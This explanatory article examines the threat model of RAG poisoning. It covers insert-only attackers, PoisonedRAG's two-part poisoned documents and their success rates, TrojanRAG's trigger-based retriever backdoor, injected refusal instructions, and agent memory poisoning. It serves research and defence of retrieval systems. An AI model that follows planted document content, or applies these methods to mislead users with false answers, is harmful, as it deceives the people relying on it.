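# The threat model of RAG poisoning: attackers who can add documents but cannot retrain the models

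## Retrieval-augmented generation and the idea of a threat model

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a search step fetches a few pieces of text from a collection of documents, and a language model uses them to answer a question. Bing Search, Perplexity and Google's AI Overviews work roughly this way, and companies use the same design to build chatbots that answer from their own files. This design is useful because a language model's training stops at some date and covers some fields thinly, while a document collection can hold last week's news or a hospital's current guidelines.

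*Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks* (Lewis, Perez and colleagues, 2020) introduced the name and the basic design. Lewis and colleagues split a copy of Wikipedia into 21 million chunks of 100 words and trained a system to answer from whichever chunks the search returned. In one experiment, they switched between collections from December 2016 and December 2018 without retraining the system, and asked it about 82 world leaders' posts whose holders had changed between those dates. It named 70% of the 2016 office-holders correctly with the 2016 collection, and 68% of the 2018 ones with the 2018 collection. When the collection and the year did not match, accuracy fell to 12% and 4%. Lewis and colleagues counted this as an advantage and described the system's memory as "human-writable". An attacker who can write to that memory can also change the system's answers without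 retraining it.

### From a question to an answer

Before anyone asks a question, the operator (whoever runs the system) gathers documents and cuts them into passages, the units that the system stores and fetches. An embedding model then turns each passage into a vector, a list of numbers (usually hundreds), so that texts with similar meanings get similar vectors. The stored passages make up the knowledge base, which many papers call the corpus or the database.

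Suppose a user now asks, "When did the Apple iPhone SE come out?" The system turns the question into a vector as well, and the retriever, the component that ranks passages, gives every passage T a score for the question Q. Zou, Geng and colleagues (2024), in *PoisonedRAG*, an early study of attacks on such systems, write the score as

S(Q, T) = Sim(f_Q(Q), f_T(T))

where f_Q is the encoder for questions, f_T is the encoder for passages (some retrievers use one encoder for both), and Sim is a measure of similarity between two vectors. A common choice is the dot product: multiply the vectors number by number and add up the results. With invented vectors of only two numbers, a question at (0.8, 0.6) and a passage about the phone's launch at (0.9, 0.5) score 0.72 + 0.30 = 1.02, while a passage about apple orchards at (0.1, 0.7) scores 0.08 + 0.42 = 0.50. The launch passage ranks higher. Cosine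 similarity, the other usual choice, does the same sum and then divides out the lengths of the vectors.

The retriever keeps the k highest-scoring passages, called the top-k, where k is a small number such as 5 or 10. The generator, the language model that writes the answer, receives these passages along with the question and a system prompt, which contains the operator's standing instructions. Zou and colleagues used a prompt that instructs the model to answer briefly from the passages it receives and to reply "I don't know" if the answer is not there. In the iPhone case, the generator would receive several passages about the phone and, if all goes well, answer with a date.

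The retrieved passages strongly influence the answer, but the generator can also draw on its own training. On one test set, Lewis and colleagues found that their system correctly answered 11.8% of the questions for which no retrieved document contained the correct answer. No step in this standard design checks whether a passage is true. The score measures how close a passage is to the question, and a false passage about the iPhone SE can be just as close as an accurate one.

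Several parties supply the parts of a RAG system. The text usually comes from outside authors, such as Wikipedia editors, journalists and people who publish web pages, or from a company's own staff if the system is private. A research group or technology firm publishes the embedding model. Nvidia's RAG framework ChatRTX, for example, by default uses one that anyone can download from Hugging Face, the public repository for AI models. Another firm typically provides the generator, either by releasing its weights (the numbers set during training), as Meta does with its Llama models, or by selling access through an interface, as OpenAI does with GPT-4. The studies covered in *A Systematic Literature Review of Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) follow this pattern. They repeatedly use ready-made embedding models such as E5, BGE and MiniLM, and Llama 2 in several sizes, occasionally with extra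 training by the research team. The operator chooses the sources and models, splits up the documents, writes the system prompt and sets k.

### What a threat model states

An attacker could be in any of these positions, and some are much more dangerous than others. A Wikipedia editor can change some of the text, while the publisher of the embedding model could change how the system ranks everything. A threat model specifies which attacker a study considers. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019), a guide to testing the defences of machine-learning systems, describes a threat model as a set of assumptions about the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities.

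In RAG poisoning, the attacker's goal is normally narrow. The attacker picks a target question and a false target answer, and wants the system to give that answer to that question. Zou and colleagues use the example of "Who is the CEO of OpenAI?" with the target answer "Tim Cook". Assumptions about knowledge include whether the attacker knows which embedding model the operator chose or what the existing passages contain. Capabilities are what the attacker can do, such as add documents, delete them or alter a model. A poisoned document is one that an attacker adds to change the system's answers.

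An attack result means little without these details, because an attacker with no limits always wins. Someone with the operator's password can make the system output anything, so a 100% success rate for that person would be uninformative. Defences need a stated threat model too. Carlini and colleagues point out that without one, a defence's claims are either impossible or trivially easy to refute, since nobody has said which attacks count. They also argue that someone who gets past a defence by means its threat model excludes may have learned something useful, but has not broken the defence.

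*Physical AI* (2026), a survey of AI systems such as robots, warns against ranking success rates from different threat models together. In RAG research, for example, the attacker in *DisarmRAG* (2025) adds documents and also edits the retriever, then uploads the edited version to a public model repository. The attack works only if an operator adopts that copy, so its success rate has little bearing on an operator who got the retriever from its original publisher. Threat models can also differ, less obviously, in whether the attacker knows the questions in advance. *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) separates attacks on a fixed set of known questions from attacks on whatever users may ask later, and puts PoisonedRAG in the first group.

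A threat model is also an assumption, and an experiment that adopts it does not test it. *ToxicRAG* (2026) is unusually explicit about this. It assumes an attacker who can add one document per target question but cannot change the existing documents or the models, and it leaves open whether any particular deployment allows even that much. A high success rate under such a threat model supports the claim that if someone can add documents, the system will often repeat what they contain. Establishing whether someone can add documents requires a different kind of evidence.

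### White-box and black-box access

Nearly every study uses the terms white-box and black-box to describe the attacker's knowledge. A white-box attacker has access to the model's weights, and a black-box attacker works without them. Carlini and colleagues recommend testing defences against white-box attackers, based on Kerckhoffs' principle from cryptography that a system should stay secure even when the enemy knows how it works. A defence that holds against white-box attackers also holds against black-box ones, but the reverse is not always true.

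The terms "white-box" and "black-box" are easy to misread in a RAG system because it has two models, a retriever and a generator, and an attacker may have different access to each. Zou and colleagues use "white-box" to describe access to the retriever only. In both of their settings, the attacker has no access to the generator's weights and cannot send it questions.

Papers also differ on what a black-box attacker can do. In PoisonedRAG's black-box setting, the attacker cannot even query the retriever. This is close to what *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025) lists as "no-box", meaning no knowledge of a model and no direct access to it. *Retrieved But Not Reliable* (Tran, Dang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of attacks and defences for RAG, lets a black-box attacker submit queries and see the results. Its white-box attacker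 is more powerful than most and can even fine-tune the model (train it further). Reading a model's weights is very different from changing the copy that an operator runs, but the label "white-box" can cover both. A useful description therefore names the component and specifies whether the attacker can run it and whether they can change it.

### Test collections and the attack success rate

Researchers mostly measure these attacks on three public collections of questions and passages: Natural Questions, HotpotQA and MS MARCO. *BEIR* (Thakur, Reimers and colleagues, 2021), a benchmark for search systems, put them into a common format, which the poisoning studies use.

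| Collection | Source of the text | Passages | Test questions | Average words per passage | Relevant passages per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | Wikipedia | 2,681,468 | 3,452 | 79 | 1.2 |
| HotpotQA | Wikipedia | 5,233,329 | 7,405 | 46 | 2.0 |
| MS MARCO | Web pages, via Bing | 8,841,823 | 6,980 | 56 | 1.1 |

HotpotQA's questions are longer than the others and require combining facts, so each has about two relevant passages. For poisoning, the number of relevant passages per question (last column) matters more than the total number of passages (third column). The retriever ranks passages for one question at a time, and annotators marked only one or two passages as relevant to a typical question. Zou and colleagues add five poisoned documents per target question. That is roughly one for every 536,000 genuine passages in Natural Questions, but five well-aimed documents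 face serious competition from only a few of them.

The usual measure of an attack is its attack success rate, the share of target questions for which the system gives the attacker's target answer. Refusals and wrong answers other than the target answer do not count. A system that has become useless can therefore still have a low rate, so studies of defences also report ordinary accuracy.

Studies differ in how they decide whether an answer counts as the target answer. Zou and colleagues check whether the target answer appears anywhere in the generated text. This rule is crude. In one case the generator wrote that John Williams composed *The Phantom of the Opera* "in an alternate universe", then named the real composer, and the answer still counted as a success for the attacker. Across ten combinations of attack setting and language model, the success rate under this rule was never more than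 eight percentage points from the rate they found by reading the answers themselves. The rule is accurate enough to show that an attack works, but not to rank two attacks whose success rates are a few points apart.

Measured success rates also depend on the experimental set-up. In *Safeguarding RAG Pipelines with GMTP*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025) ran the PoisonedRAG attack on an undefended system with the retriever DPR and a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 generator. The attack succeeded on 80% of target questions from Natural Questions, 89.5% from HotpotQA and 72.5% from MS MARCO. With a Llama 2 model of the same size, Zou and colleagues had reported 96%, 98% and 92% for the white-box version of their attack. Both teams added five poisoned documents per question, but Zou and colleagues passed five passages to the generator, so poisoned documents could fill every place. Kim and colleagues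 passed ten, so at least half were other text. The retrievers also differed, and Kim and colleagues used a language model to judge the answers. Any of these differences could explain part of the gap.

### The assumption

Kim and colleagues ran those attacks to test a filter for poisoned documents. The filter is based on an explicit threat model, in which the attacker can add poisoned documents to the knowledge base and can run the retriever and the generator, but cannot retrain either of them. This assumption agrees with earlier research on attacks, for which they cite four studies, including PoisonedRAG. They also argue that it fits real systems, because many draw on openly accessible databases such as Wikipedia, and many use models that third parties have published, such as Contriever for retrieval and Llama 3 for generation.

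## What the attacker can and cannot do

Kim and colleagues allow the attacker to change only one part of the system, the knowledge base, and only by adding to it. Arzanipour, Behnia and colleagues (2025), in *RAG Security and Privacy*, a paper of formal definitions for attacks on RAG, write this kind of poisoning as a set union. If D is the original knowledge base and P is the set of poisoned documents, then after the attack the system searches

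D′ = D ∪ P

The attacker adds documents to the corpus D, producing a corpus D′ that still contains all the original documents. Before the attack, the answer to a question q is G(q, R(q, D)), where R is the retriever and G is the generator. After the attack, it is G(q, R(q, D′)). The question and both models are the same, so apart from randomness in the generator, any change in the answer comes from the added documents.

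Kim and colleagues do not specify whether the attacker can also read, alter or delete existing documents, or see the system prompt. Papers on similar attacks fill most of these gaps and largely agree. Tran and colleagues use the term "insert-only" for an attacker who can add documents but cannot read or delete existing ones. *ToxicRAG* also rules out modifying them or changing the user's question. *TriShieldRAG* (Mohanty, Patel and colleagues, 2026), which tests a three-layer defence, caps the number of documents and rules out altering the stored vectors or the defence itself. *Securing AI Agents Against Prompt Injection Attacks* (2025) excludes changes to the system prompt and the application's code. In *MIRAGE* (2025), which studies single-document attacks, the attacker does not know the system prompt.

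The papers disagree about whether the attacker can modify existing documents. *Provably Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) defines a poisoner as someone who can "write to or modify the database", which is a much greater power than adding to it. Mohanty and colleagues describe an example from another study, in which an insider with valid credentials changes a tax deduction from $15,000 to $15,500 in a genuine document. The document's vector barely changes (its cosine similarity to the original stays above 0.999), so the retriever should rank it about where it did before. The altered document doesn't have to compete with the accurate version, which no longer exists. An attacker who can only add documents has to outrank the accurate version or get the generator to use the false one even when both are retrieved.

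The table lists powers an attacker might have. "Granted" means Kim and colleagues allow the power, and "denied" means they or the closest papers exclude it. "Disputed" means papers differ or Kim and colleagues' wording is ambiguous.

| Component | Power | Status | Explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge base | Insert documents | Granted | Studies usually cap the number |
| Knowledge base | Read stored documents | Denied | The attacker may still be able to read a public source, such as Wikipedia |
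| Knowledge base | Modify stored documents | Disputed | *ToxicRAG* excludes this; *Provably Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* includes it |
| Knowledge base | Delete stored documents | Denied | Tran and colleagues and *ToxicRAG* exclude this |
| Retriever | Query the deployed copy | Disputed | Zou and colleagues exclude this in their black-box setting; Tran and colleagues allow it in theirs |
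| Retriever | Run one's own copy | Granted | Requires a public model and knowing which one it is |
| Retriever | Read the weights | Disputed | A downloaded copy includes them; Zou and colleagues allow this only in their white-box setting |
| Retriever | Change the deployed weights | Denied | Kim and colleagues exclude retraining |
| Generator | Query the deployed copy | Disputed | Zou and colleagues exclude this; Arzanipour and colleagues let a black-box attacker query the system |
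| Generator | Run one's own copy | Granted | By download, or through the attacker's own account with the provider |
| Generator | Read the weights | Disputed | Possible with Llama 3 but not with GPT-4; Zou and colleagues exclude it |
| Generator | Change the deployed weights | Denied | Kim and colleagues exclude retraining |
| System prompt | Read | Denied | The prompt is unknown to the attacker in *MIRAGE* |
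| System prompt | Change | Denied | *Securing AI Agents Against Prompt Injection Attacks* excludes this |
| User's question | Know in advance | Disputed | Some attacks need a known question, others only a topic or a trigger |
| User's question | Alter | Denied | *ToxicRAG* excludes this |

### Two ways to execute the models

Kim and colleagues write that the attacker can "execute" the retriever and generator. This could mean using the operator's system or running the same models elsewhere, and most of the disputed entries for the two models come from this ambiguity.

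An attacker can type questions into the operator's system, as any customer of a public chatbot can. This tests the whole system, including the operator's documents, system prompt and filters, so it can show whether a poisoned document works. But the attacker sees only what the interface shows, which may be just the final answer, without the retrieved passages or their scores. Each attempt can also leave a record in the operator's logs.

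Running the models at home is more private and more informative about the models themselves. The attacker can download the same retriever, test any number of draft documents against a target question, and see the exact similarity scores. They can also use the downloaded weights to compute gradients, which show how small changes to a document would raise or lower its score. A home copy does not include the operator's documents, system prompt or filters, or show how many passages the operator passes to the generator.

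An attacker may have access to a RAG system's models without being able to query the system, and vice versa. A bank's internal assistant might use a retriever that anyone can download, but only answer questions from the bank's staff. A chatbot that anyone can query might use an embedding model that its owner has never released. Access to a model can also be partial. Anyone with an OpenAI account can run GPT-4 on inputs of their choice without seeing its weights, so the table separates running a model from reading its weights.

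Kim and colleagues probably mean copies of the models that the attacker runs. Their examples, Contriever and Llama 3, can be downloaded, and elsewhere in the paper they describe attackers who know which retriever a system uses but cannot train it. Two of the three attacks they test also choose words using the retriever's gradients, which an attacker could not get from a chatbot's answers. Still, their wording does not rule out querying the deployed system, and a defence that claims to cover their assumption should probably allow for both kinds of access.

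The threat models in related papers fit this attacker poorly. *Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation against Poisoning Attacks* (2025) follows Zou and colleagues in assuming that the attacker cannot query the generator. Arzanipour and colleagues let their black-box attacker query the system, but they treat white-box access as a sign of an insider or a leak. That inference fails when the models are public, because a stranger who downloads Contriever has the retriever's weights without help from anyone inside the organisation, and may still know nothing about its documents.

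### Why it matters that the attacker cannot retrain

The ban on retraining must apply only to the copies that the operator runs. An attacker can fine-tune a downloaded Llama model, but doing so has no effect on the operator's copy. Tran and colleagues' white-box attacker, who can fine-tune the model, therefore fits this threat model only if the model is the attacker's own copy.

An attacker who only adds documents to the knowledge base does not need to tamper with the model. Corrupting the model would require either a way into its training, such as a job with the developer or influence over the training data, or getting operators to adopt an altered copy. Zou and colleagues argue that this can be difficult when the model comes from a large company such as Meta or Google.

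Because the attacker cannot retrain the models, nobody can find the attack by inspecting the weights. An operator could verify that both models match the files their publishers released, and the system would still give the false answer, because the false claim is in a document. Replacing the generator with a newer one would not remove that document.

*TrojanRAG* (Cheng, Ding and colleagues, 2024) describes an attacker who does retrain a model. The attacker puts a backdoor in the retriever, meaning hidden behaviour that a trigger activates, then publishes the retriever and a knowledge base on a third-party platform as a tool for keeping a language model up to date. Anyone who connects this package to their own language model also installs the backdoor.

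The attacker starts by choosing triggers. Some are short strings such as "cf" and "tq", which the attacker can include in a question on purpose. Others are ordinary phrases such as "Can you tell me?", which users may type without knowing their effect. Next, the attacker has a language model write passages that support the chosen false answers, and adds those passages to the knowledge base. The attacker also extracts the people, things and relationships in each question and uses them to help match questions to passages.

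The last step is to train the retriever. For a question q with a trigger and the poisoned passage t that it should retrieve, the training minimises a contrastive loss of roughly this form:

loss = −log [ exp(s(q, t)/α) / Σ exp(s(q, k)/α) ]

Here s is the similarity score, the sum runs over randomly chosen irrelevant passages k, and α is a constant that controls how strongly differences in similarity affect the loss. The loss falls as the question moves closer to the poisoned passage and further from the others. Cheng and colleagues train on ordinary questions at the same time, so that the retriever still works normally without the trigger.

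The generator's weights do not change in this attack. With a Llama 2 generator and questions from Natural Questions, Cheng and colleagues report that the system produced the attacker's exact answer 89.5% of the time, compared with 1.5% for the clean baseline. This success rate is for a different attacker from Kim and colleagues', one who can train the retriever to rank the attacker's passage highly. An attacker who can only add documents must write a passage that an unmodified retriever will rank highly. The retriever's altered weights are also evidence that an investigator could find.

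An attacker can use a trigger without retraining a model. Tran and colleagues distinguish training-time backdoors, which are in a model's weights, from test-time backdoors, where the attacker only adds documents, written so that the retriever fetches them when a question contains the trigger. Phantom, one of the attacks that Kim and colleagues test, is a test-time backdoor, so it fits the assumption that attackers cannot retrain the models.

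### Attackers with other kinds of access

Training-data poisoning is easy to confuse with RAG poisoning because in both cases the attacker may only publish text. In training-data poisoning, a developer trains a model on that text, and it affects answers through the weights. In the notation above, R or G changes and D can stay the same. The text has to be in place before training, and deleting it afterwards does not repair the model. In RAG poisoning, a document can take effect once the operator has indexed it, and deleting it usually ends the attack, but Mohanty and colleagues mention that a false answer can outlast its source document if the system caches answers.

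Someone who types malicious prompts changes q instead. The user might try to get around the model's safety rules or add text that makes the retriever fetch a false passage, as in GGPP, an attack covered in *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation*. The answer normally goes back to the person who typed the question, so this is a poor way to deceive anyone else. A user might also try to extract private documents. *Provably Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* assumes that this attacker can query the system but has no control over the database, which is nearly the reverse of insert-only access. Some attacks combine the two kinds of access, such as PIDP-Attack, also in the survey, which pairs poisoned passages with extra text at the end of the user's question. It therefore needs more power than Kim and colleagues allow.

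An intruder who has taken over the database server can replace D with anything. They could delete every accurate passage on a topic, or give a false passage a vector that ranks it first. Poisoning would then be a lesser concern, and a defence that only looks for suspicious additions would miss much of the damage.

Software does not always enforce the boundary between a contributor and an intruder. Mohanty and colleagues point out that FAISS, a vector search library, does not track who owns a document or who may write to the index. The application around it has to impose those limits. If the application lets every contributor overwrite and delete entries, those contributors have more than insert-only access.

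### False facts and hidden instructions

An indirect prompt injection is an instruction that an attacker places in material a language model will read, such as a web page or an email, hoping the model will follow it. Papers on RAG poisoning often present this as a separate threat. Mohanty and colleagues call it "related but distinct", and *ToxicRAG* makes a similar distinction because its poisoned documents contain false statements rather than instructions.

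An attacker who can add a document can fill it with false claims or with instructions to the model. For example, to make a system name Tim Cook as the head of OpenAI, an attacker could add a false report of his appointment or an instruction to give his name. Both attacks fall under the same threat model because a threat model describes the attacker's access, and both need the same access.

*Securing AI Agents Against Prompt Injection Attacks* studies prompt injection, but its attacker can influence what is in the document collection and cannot modify the model, which is close to Kim and colleagues' assumption. The attacker's goals can go beyond a false answer to one question to include extracting sensitive information and causing unintended actions. Tran and colleagues similarly treat added documents as a route shared by several attacks, in which a document may provide misleading evidence,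 be retrieved by a trigger, or carry instructions.

Kim and colleagues test both false information and instructions under their single assumption. The PoisonedRAG documents contain false information. The documents in the other two attacks instruct the model to refuse to answer, and are designed to be retrieved when a question contains the word "iPhone". On the undefended system with the DPR retriever and Natural Questions, the refusal attacks succeeded for 24% and 13% of questions, compared with 80% for the false information. However, each refusal attack used only five documents for all the questions together, while the false-information attack used five for each of 200 questions, or 1,000 in total. The results therefore don't show that instructions are generally weaker.

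Indirect prompt injection also occurs without RAG poisoning. An assistant that summarises incoming email can encounter a malicious instruction even if it has no knowledge base. When the instruction is in a knowledge base, the retriever must first select the document that contains it. Zou and colleagues give this as one reason why ordinary prompt injection performs worse than their attack on RAG systems. They also argue that instructions are easier to detect than false statements.

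### Cases near the boundary

Editing an existing wiki page modifies the wiki, but Tran and colleagues use it as an example of insert-only access, and Mohanty and colleagues count anyone who can edit a shared wiki page as a black-box attacker. Whether the edit only inserts text into the knowledge base depends on what the attacker changes. If the attacker adds a self-contained paragraph, the operator's next import adds a passage and the accurate passages remain, much as in D ∪ P. If the attacker overwrites an accurate sentence, an import that replaces the old page also removes that sentence from the knowledge base. An insert-only attacker cannot do this, but a wiki editor has permission to make both kinds of edit. Experiments that keep every original passage may therefore underestimate what a wiki editor can do, at least until someone reverts the change.

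An operator might fine-tune the retriever on text from its own knowledge base without noticing that some of it is poisoned. This fits the wording of the assumption that attackers can add documents but cannot retrain the models, because the attacker only added a document and the operator did the retraining. But the attacker may have influenced the retriever's weights, which the assumption is supposed to rule out.

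The surveys classify retriever backdoors differently. *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* lists under knowledge poisoning an attack called Backdoored Retrievers, which links a trigger to poisoned passages during the retriever's fine-tuning. Under Tran and colleagues' scheme, this is a training-time backdoor. Their scheme is more useful to a defender, because deleting the poisoned document is enough before fine-tuning begins, but afterwards the retriever may also need replacing. The distinction also matters for Kim and colleagues' filter, which uses the retriever's gradients to find the words that contribute most to a document's score. They tested it with ready-made retrievers from Hugging Face, and those results do not establish that it would work with a retriever that an attacker had influenced.

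Some chatbots store users' messages and search them when answering later questions, so an attacker can add a document by typing a message. *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* classifies attacks on the memory of AI agents (systems that can take actions as well as answer questions) as knowledge poisoning. Its examples are AgentPoison, MINJA and MemoryGraft, in which the attacker plants records that affect what the agent later retrieves, plans or does. The attacker can do this with a small amount of planted material. Mohanty and colleagues cite poisoning rates below 0.1% for AgentPoison.

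How well this threat model fits a chatbot's memory depends mostly on whether users share that memory. If they do, one person's message can affect another person's answer, and the model fits well. The attacker can also query the deployed system, because they add records by chatting with it. If each user has a separate memory, attackers can only mislead themselves, and the attack is closer to typing malicious prompts.

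The assumption that attackers cannot retrain the models excludes embedding models that had a backdoor before their release. This holds even if the operator doesn't know about the backdoor, because an attacker has trained the retriever that the operator runs. *TrojanRAG* and *DisarmRAG* describe such attacks, and *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* lists another, in which a backdoor in a reusable encoder leads to demographic bias. Security specialists often call this a supply-chain attack. The OECD's summary of a taxonomy from NIST, the US standards agency, lists supply-chain attacks separately from direct and indirect prompt injection.

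This partly conflicts with Kim and colleagues' argument that the assumption is realistic because many systems use third-party models. Public models give outsiders a copy to run, but they also make operators depend on weights that someone else trained. The assumption is therefore safer for an operator who checks that the file is the original publisher's than for one who installs a modified version from an unknown account.

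## What an inserted document must achieve to change an answer

An attacker who can only add documents must get the retriever to select them and the generator to rely on them, even when the retriever also returns genuine passages. Zou and colleagues framed this as an optimisation problem, and later attacks have largely kept their formulation.

### From the attacker's goal to two conditions

Suppose the attacker has M target questions, q₁ to q_M, and a false target answer aᵢ for each question qᵢ. In the notation used earlier, with D as the original knowledge base, R as the retriever and G as the generator, the attacker looks for the set of poisoned documents P that maximises

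(1/M) Σ 1[ G(qᵢ, R(qᵢ, D ∪ P)) = aᵢ ]

The sum runs over all target questions, and 1[…] equals 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. The whole expression is therefore the attack success rate. The attacker controls only P, which may contain at most N documents per question.

Zou and colleagues' attacker cannot solve this problem directly, or even calculate the expression for a given P, because they cannot read the knowledge base or query the generator. So Zou and colleagues replace it with two conditions that the attacker can aim for one document at a time. For a document p, a target question q and a target answer a:

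- The retrieval condition is p ∈ R(q, D ∪ P). The retriever must place p among the top-k passages, or the generator never sees it.
- The generation condition is G(q, {p}) = a. The generator must give the target answer when p is the only passage it receives.

The generation condition is artificial because it considers a document alone, while the generator normally receives several passages. The reasoning is that a document that works alone is also more likely to work alongside others. Only the retrieval condition is strictly necessary, although Zou and colleagues call both necessary. If the retriever selects none of the poisoned documents, the attack cannot change the answer. But a document can meet the generation condition and still fail next to a genuine passage, and two documents might together produce the target answer when neither would alone.

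The conditions can also conflict. A document that only repeats the question will score very highly but gives the generator no answer to copy, while a fluent false article supplies an answer but may rank below the genuine passages. Zou and colleagues therefore give each document two parts. In their black-box version, the first part is the target question itself, which they assume no other text would match more closely. The second part is about 30 words of false text written by a language model. The attacker tests this text on their own language model and requests another version if the model doesn't return the target answer. On Natural Questions, this took an average of 1.6 attempts per document.

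### A worked example

For the question "When did the Apple iPhone SE come out?", the correct answer is 31 March 2016 and the attacker's target answer is 15 April 2015. In this example, the system passes five passages to the generator, and the six best genuine passages, G1 to G6, have invented similarity scores between 0.91 and 0.78. G1 and G3 give the correct date. The others are about the phone but don't cover its release.

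| Place | No attack | One poisoned document scoring 0.74 | One poisoned document scoring 0.86 | Five poisoned documents scoring 0.93 to 0.97 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | G1 (0.91) | G1 (0.91) | G1 (0.91) | Poisoned (0.97) |
| 2 | G2 (0.88) | G2 (0.88) | G2 (0.88) | Poisoned (0.96) |
| 3 | G3 (0.85) | G3 (0.85) | Poisoned (0.86) | Poisoned (0.95) |
| 4 | G4 (0.83) | G4 (0.83) | G3 (0.85) | Poisoned (0.94) |
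| 5 | G5 (0.80) | G5 (0.80) | G4 (0.83) | Poisoned (0.93) |

The document that scores 0.74 ranks seventh, behind G6 at 0.78. The generator receives the same text as before the attack, so the document has no effect, however convincing it is.

At 0.86, the document ranks third and pushes out G5. The generator has one passage with the false date and two with the correct one, and the answer depends on how it handles the contradiction.

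In the last column, the poisoned documents fill every place in the retrieval results. G1 and G3 are still in the knowledge base, but the generator receives only documents that give the false date.

A poisoned document enters the top five if it scores above G5's 0.80, but filling all five places takes five poisoned documents that each score above G1's 0.91. The number of passages about other subjects in the knowledge base does not change these thresholds.

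### How often the attack works

For their main experiment, Zou and colleagues randomly selected 100 closed questions, which have a specific factual answer, from each of Natural Questions, HotpotQA and MS MARCO. GPT-4 generated a false answer to each, and the team checked by hand that it differed from the correct one. For each question, the system retrieved five passages with Contriever and passed them to the generator, which was Google's PaLM 2 by default. Before the attack, the system correctly answered 70% of the questions from Natural Questions, 80% from HotpotQA and 83% from MS MARCO.

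Zou and colleagues then added five poisoned documents per question, without access to the retriever. The system gave the target answer to 97% of the questions from Natural Questions, 99% from HotpotQA and 91% from MS MARCO. These rates were higher than its accuracy before the attack. Seven other generators, including GPT-4, gave similar results, and the lowest success rate for any combination of generator and collection was 88%. The attack worked about as well on a Wikipedia collection of 21 million passages.

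The attack produced the target answer for 97% of the 100 Natural Questions items, but the system had already been failing on 30 of them, so some of the target answers replaced a different mistake or an "I don't know" rather than a correct answer.

Zou and colleagues also tested the attack on more elaborate RAG designs. Self-RAG trains the generator to decide when to use retrieved text and to review its own output, and CRAG adds a model that grades the relevance of retrieved passages. On Natural Questions, the attack succeeded 77% of the time against Self-RAG and 78% against CRAG. Both designs aim to base answers on more relevant passages, which helps little when the poisoned documents are highly relevant. The attack succeeded less often against an agent that alternates between reasoning and searching, with rates of 72% on Natural Questions, 58% on HotpotQA and 52% on MS MARCO. One possible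 reason is that the agent writes its own search queries, which may differ from the question the attacker prepared for.

### Testing the two conditions separately

If both conditions matter, a document that meets only one of them should usually fail. Zou and colleagues' comparison attacks can be used to check this. The table shows what share of the five places the added documents took on average, followed by the attack success rate. Each attack had five documents available per question.

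| What the documents contain | Natural Questions | HotpotQA | MS MARCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| The target question only | 100% of places, 3% success | 100% of places, 6% success | 100% of places, 2% success |
| Text optimised only to make a language model give the target answer | 0% of places, 2% success | 0% of places, 1% success | 0% of places, 2% success |
| False text only | 48% of places, 69% success | 99% of places, 100% success | 36% of places, 57% success |
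| The target question and false text | 96% of places, 97% success | 100% of places, 99% success | 89% of places, 91% success |

The first two rows are the clearest evidence for the conditions. Copies of the question filled every place among the retrieved documents but almost never produced the target answer. The optimised text, a string of characters tuned against another language model, never reached the generator.

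False text without the question added did much better than either. On Natural Questions, it filled about 2.4 of the five places on average and still succeeded 69% of the time, because a text that answers a question tends to resemble it anyway. Adding the question raised the success rate by 28 percentage points on Natural Questions and 34 on MS MARCO.

On HotpotQA, however, the false text alone took nearly every place in the retrieved results and succeeded on all 100 questions. HotpotQA's questions are long and specific, so a text that answers one probably repeats most of its names and details. An attacker may therefore meet the retrieval condition just by writing a false statement about an unusual subject.

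### Results on newer models

The generators in these experiments date from 2022 and 2023. *Uncovering Competing Poisoning Attacks in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested the black-box version of PoisonedRAG on several later ones, again with five poisoned documents per question and five retrieved passages. The attack succeeded 91.5% of the time with Gemini 2.5 Flash, 90.5% with Claude 4 Sonnet and 85.6% with DeepSeek R1. The rate was lower with Llama 3 8B, a small open model (73.8%), and GPT-4o (62.8%).

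Newer and more capable models were not consistently harder to mislead, and two of the strongest in the group gave the target answer more often than Llama 3 8B did. *DenialRAG* (Zhurekbay, Liu and Li, 2026) attributes the vulnerability to models' tendency to follow a coherent, authoritative passage that contradicts what they learned in training. This tendency is useful in normal operation because the passage may well be more recent. Lewis and colleagues relied on it when they updated their system's answers about world leaders by switching to a newer copy of Wikipedia. A generator that always followed its training over the documents would resist poisoning, but it would also ignore the updates that RAG is meant to provide.

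Zhurekbay and colleagues also tested models from the GPT-5 series, but with only one poisoned document per question. Knowing how much that number matters helps when comparing these results with the earlier ones.

### How many documents the attack needs

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) object in *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* that PoisonedRAG works only when the poisoned texts outnumber the retrieved texts that support the correct answer. They argue that an attacker may struggle to get that many documents into a knowledge base, and that a cluster of similar documents is easier to notice. To estimate how many would be needed, they took 50 questions from Natural Questions and had GPT-4o-mini judge which of the top five passages retrieved without an attack were relevant. Most questions had fewer than three relevant passages, and only a few had four. Five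 poisoned documents would outnumber the relevant passages in all these cases.

Zou and colleagues had measured the effect of numbers themselves. They fixed how many of the five passages were poisoned and recorded how often the generator gave the target answer:

| Poisoned documents among the five passages | Natural Questions | HotpotQA | MS MARCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48% | 54% | 44% |
| 2 | 76% | 64% | 65% |
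| 3 | 84% | 78% | 84% |
| 4 | 90% | 88% | 93% |
| 5 | 100% | 100% | 99% |

Adding more poisoned documents clearly helps the attacker, but one document in five was enough about half the time. Zhang and colleagues found much the same when they ran PoisonedRAG with a single poisoned document per question. Without access to the retriever, the attack succeeded on 52% to 69% of the questions from Natural Questions, depending on which of four GPT models wrote the answer. Their claim that the attack works *only* when poisoned documents outnumber the others is therefore too strong.

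A weaker version could still be right. A single poisoned document is not always outnumbered, because many of the passages a retriever returns don't answer the question. If only one of the other four gives the correct answer, each answer has one passage supporting it, and if none does, the poisoned document is the only one with an answer. Determining how much of the 48% comes from such cases would require success rates broken down by the number of correct passages in the top five.

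The objection is also right about the practical difficulty. An attacker who needs five documents for each question must get all five past whoever maintains the source, so targeting 100 questions takes 500 documents.

### Documents that argue against the correct answer

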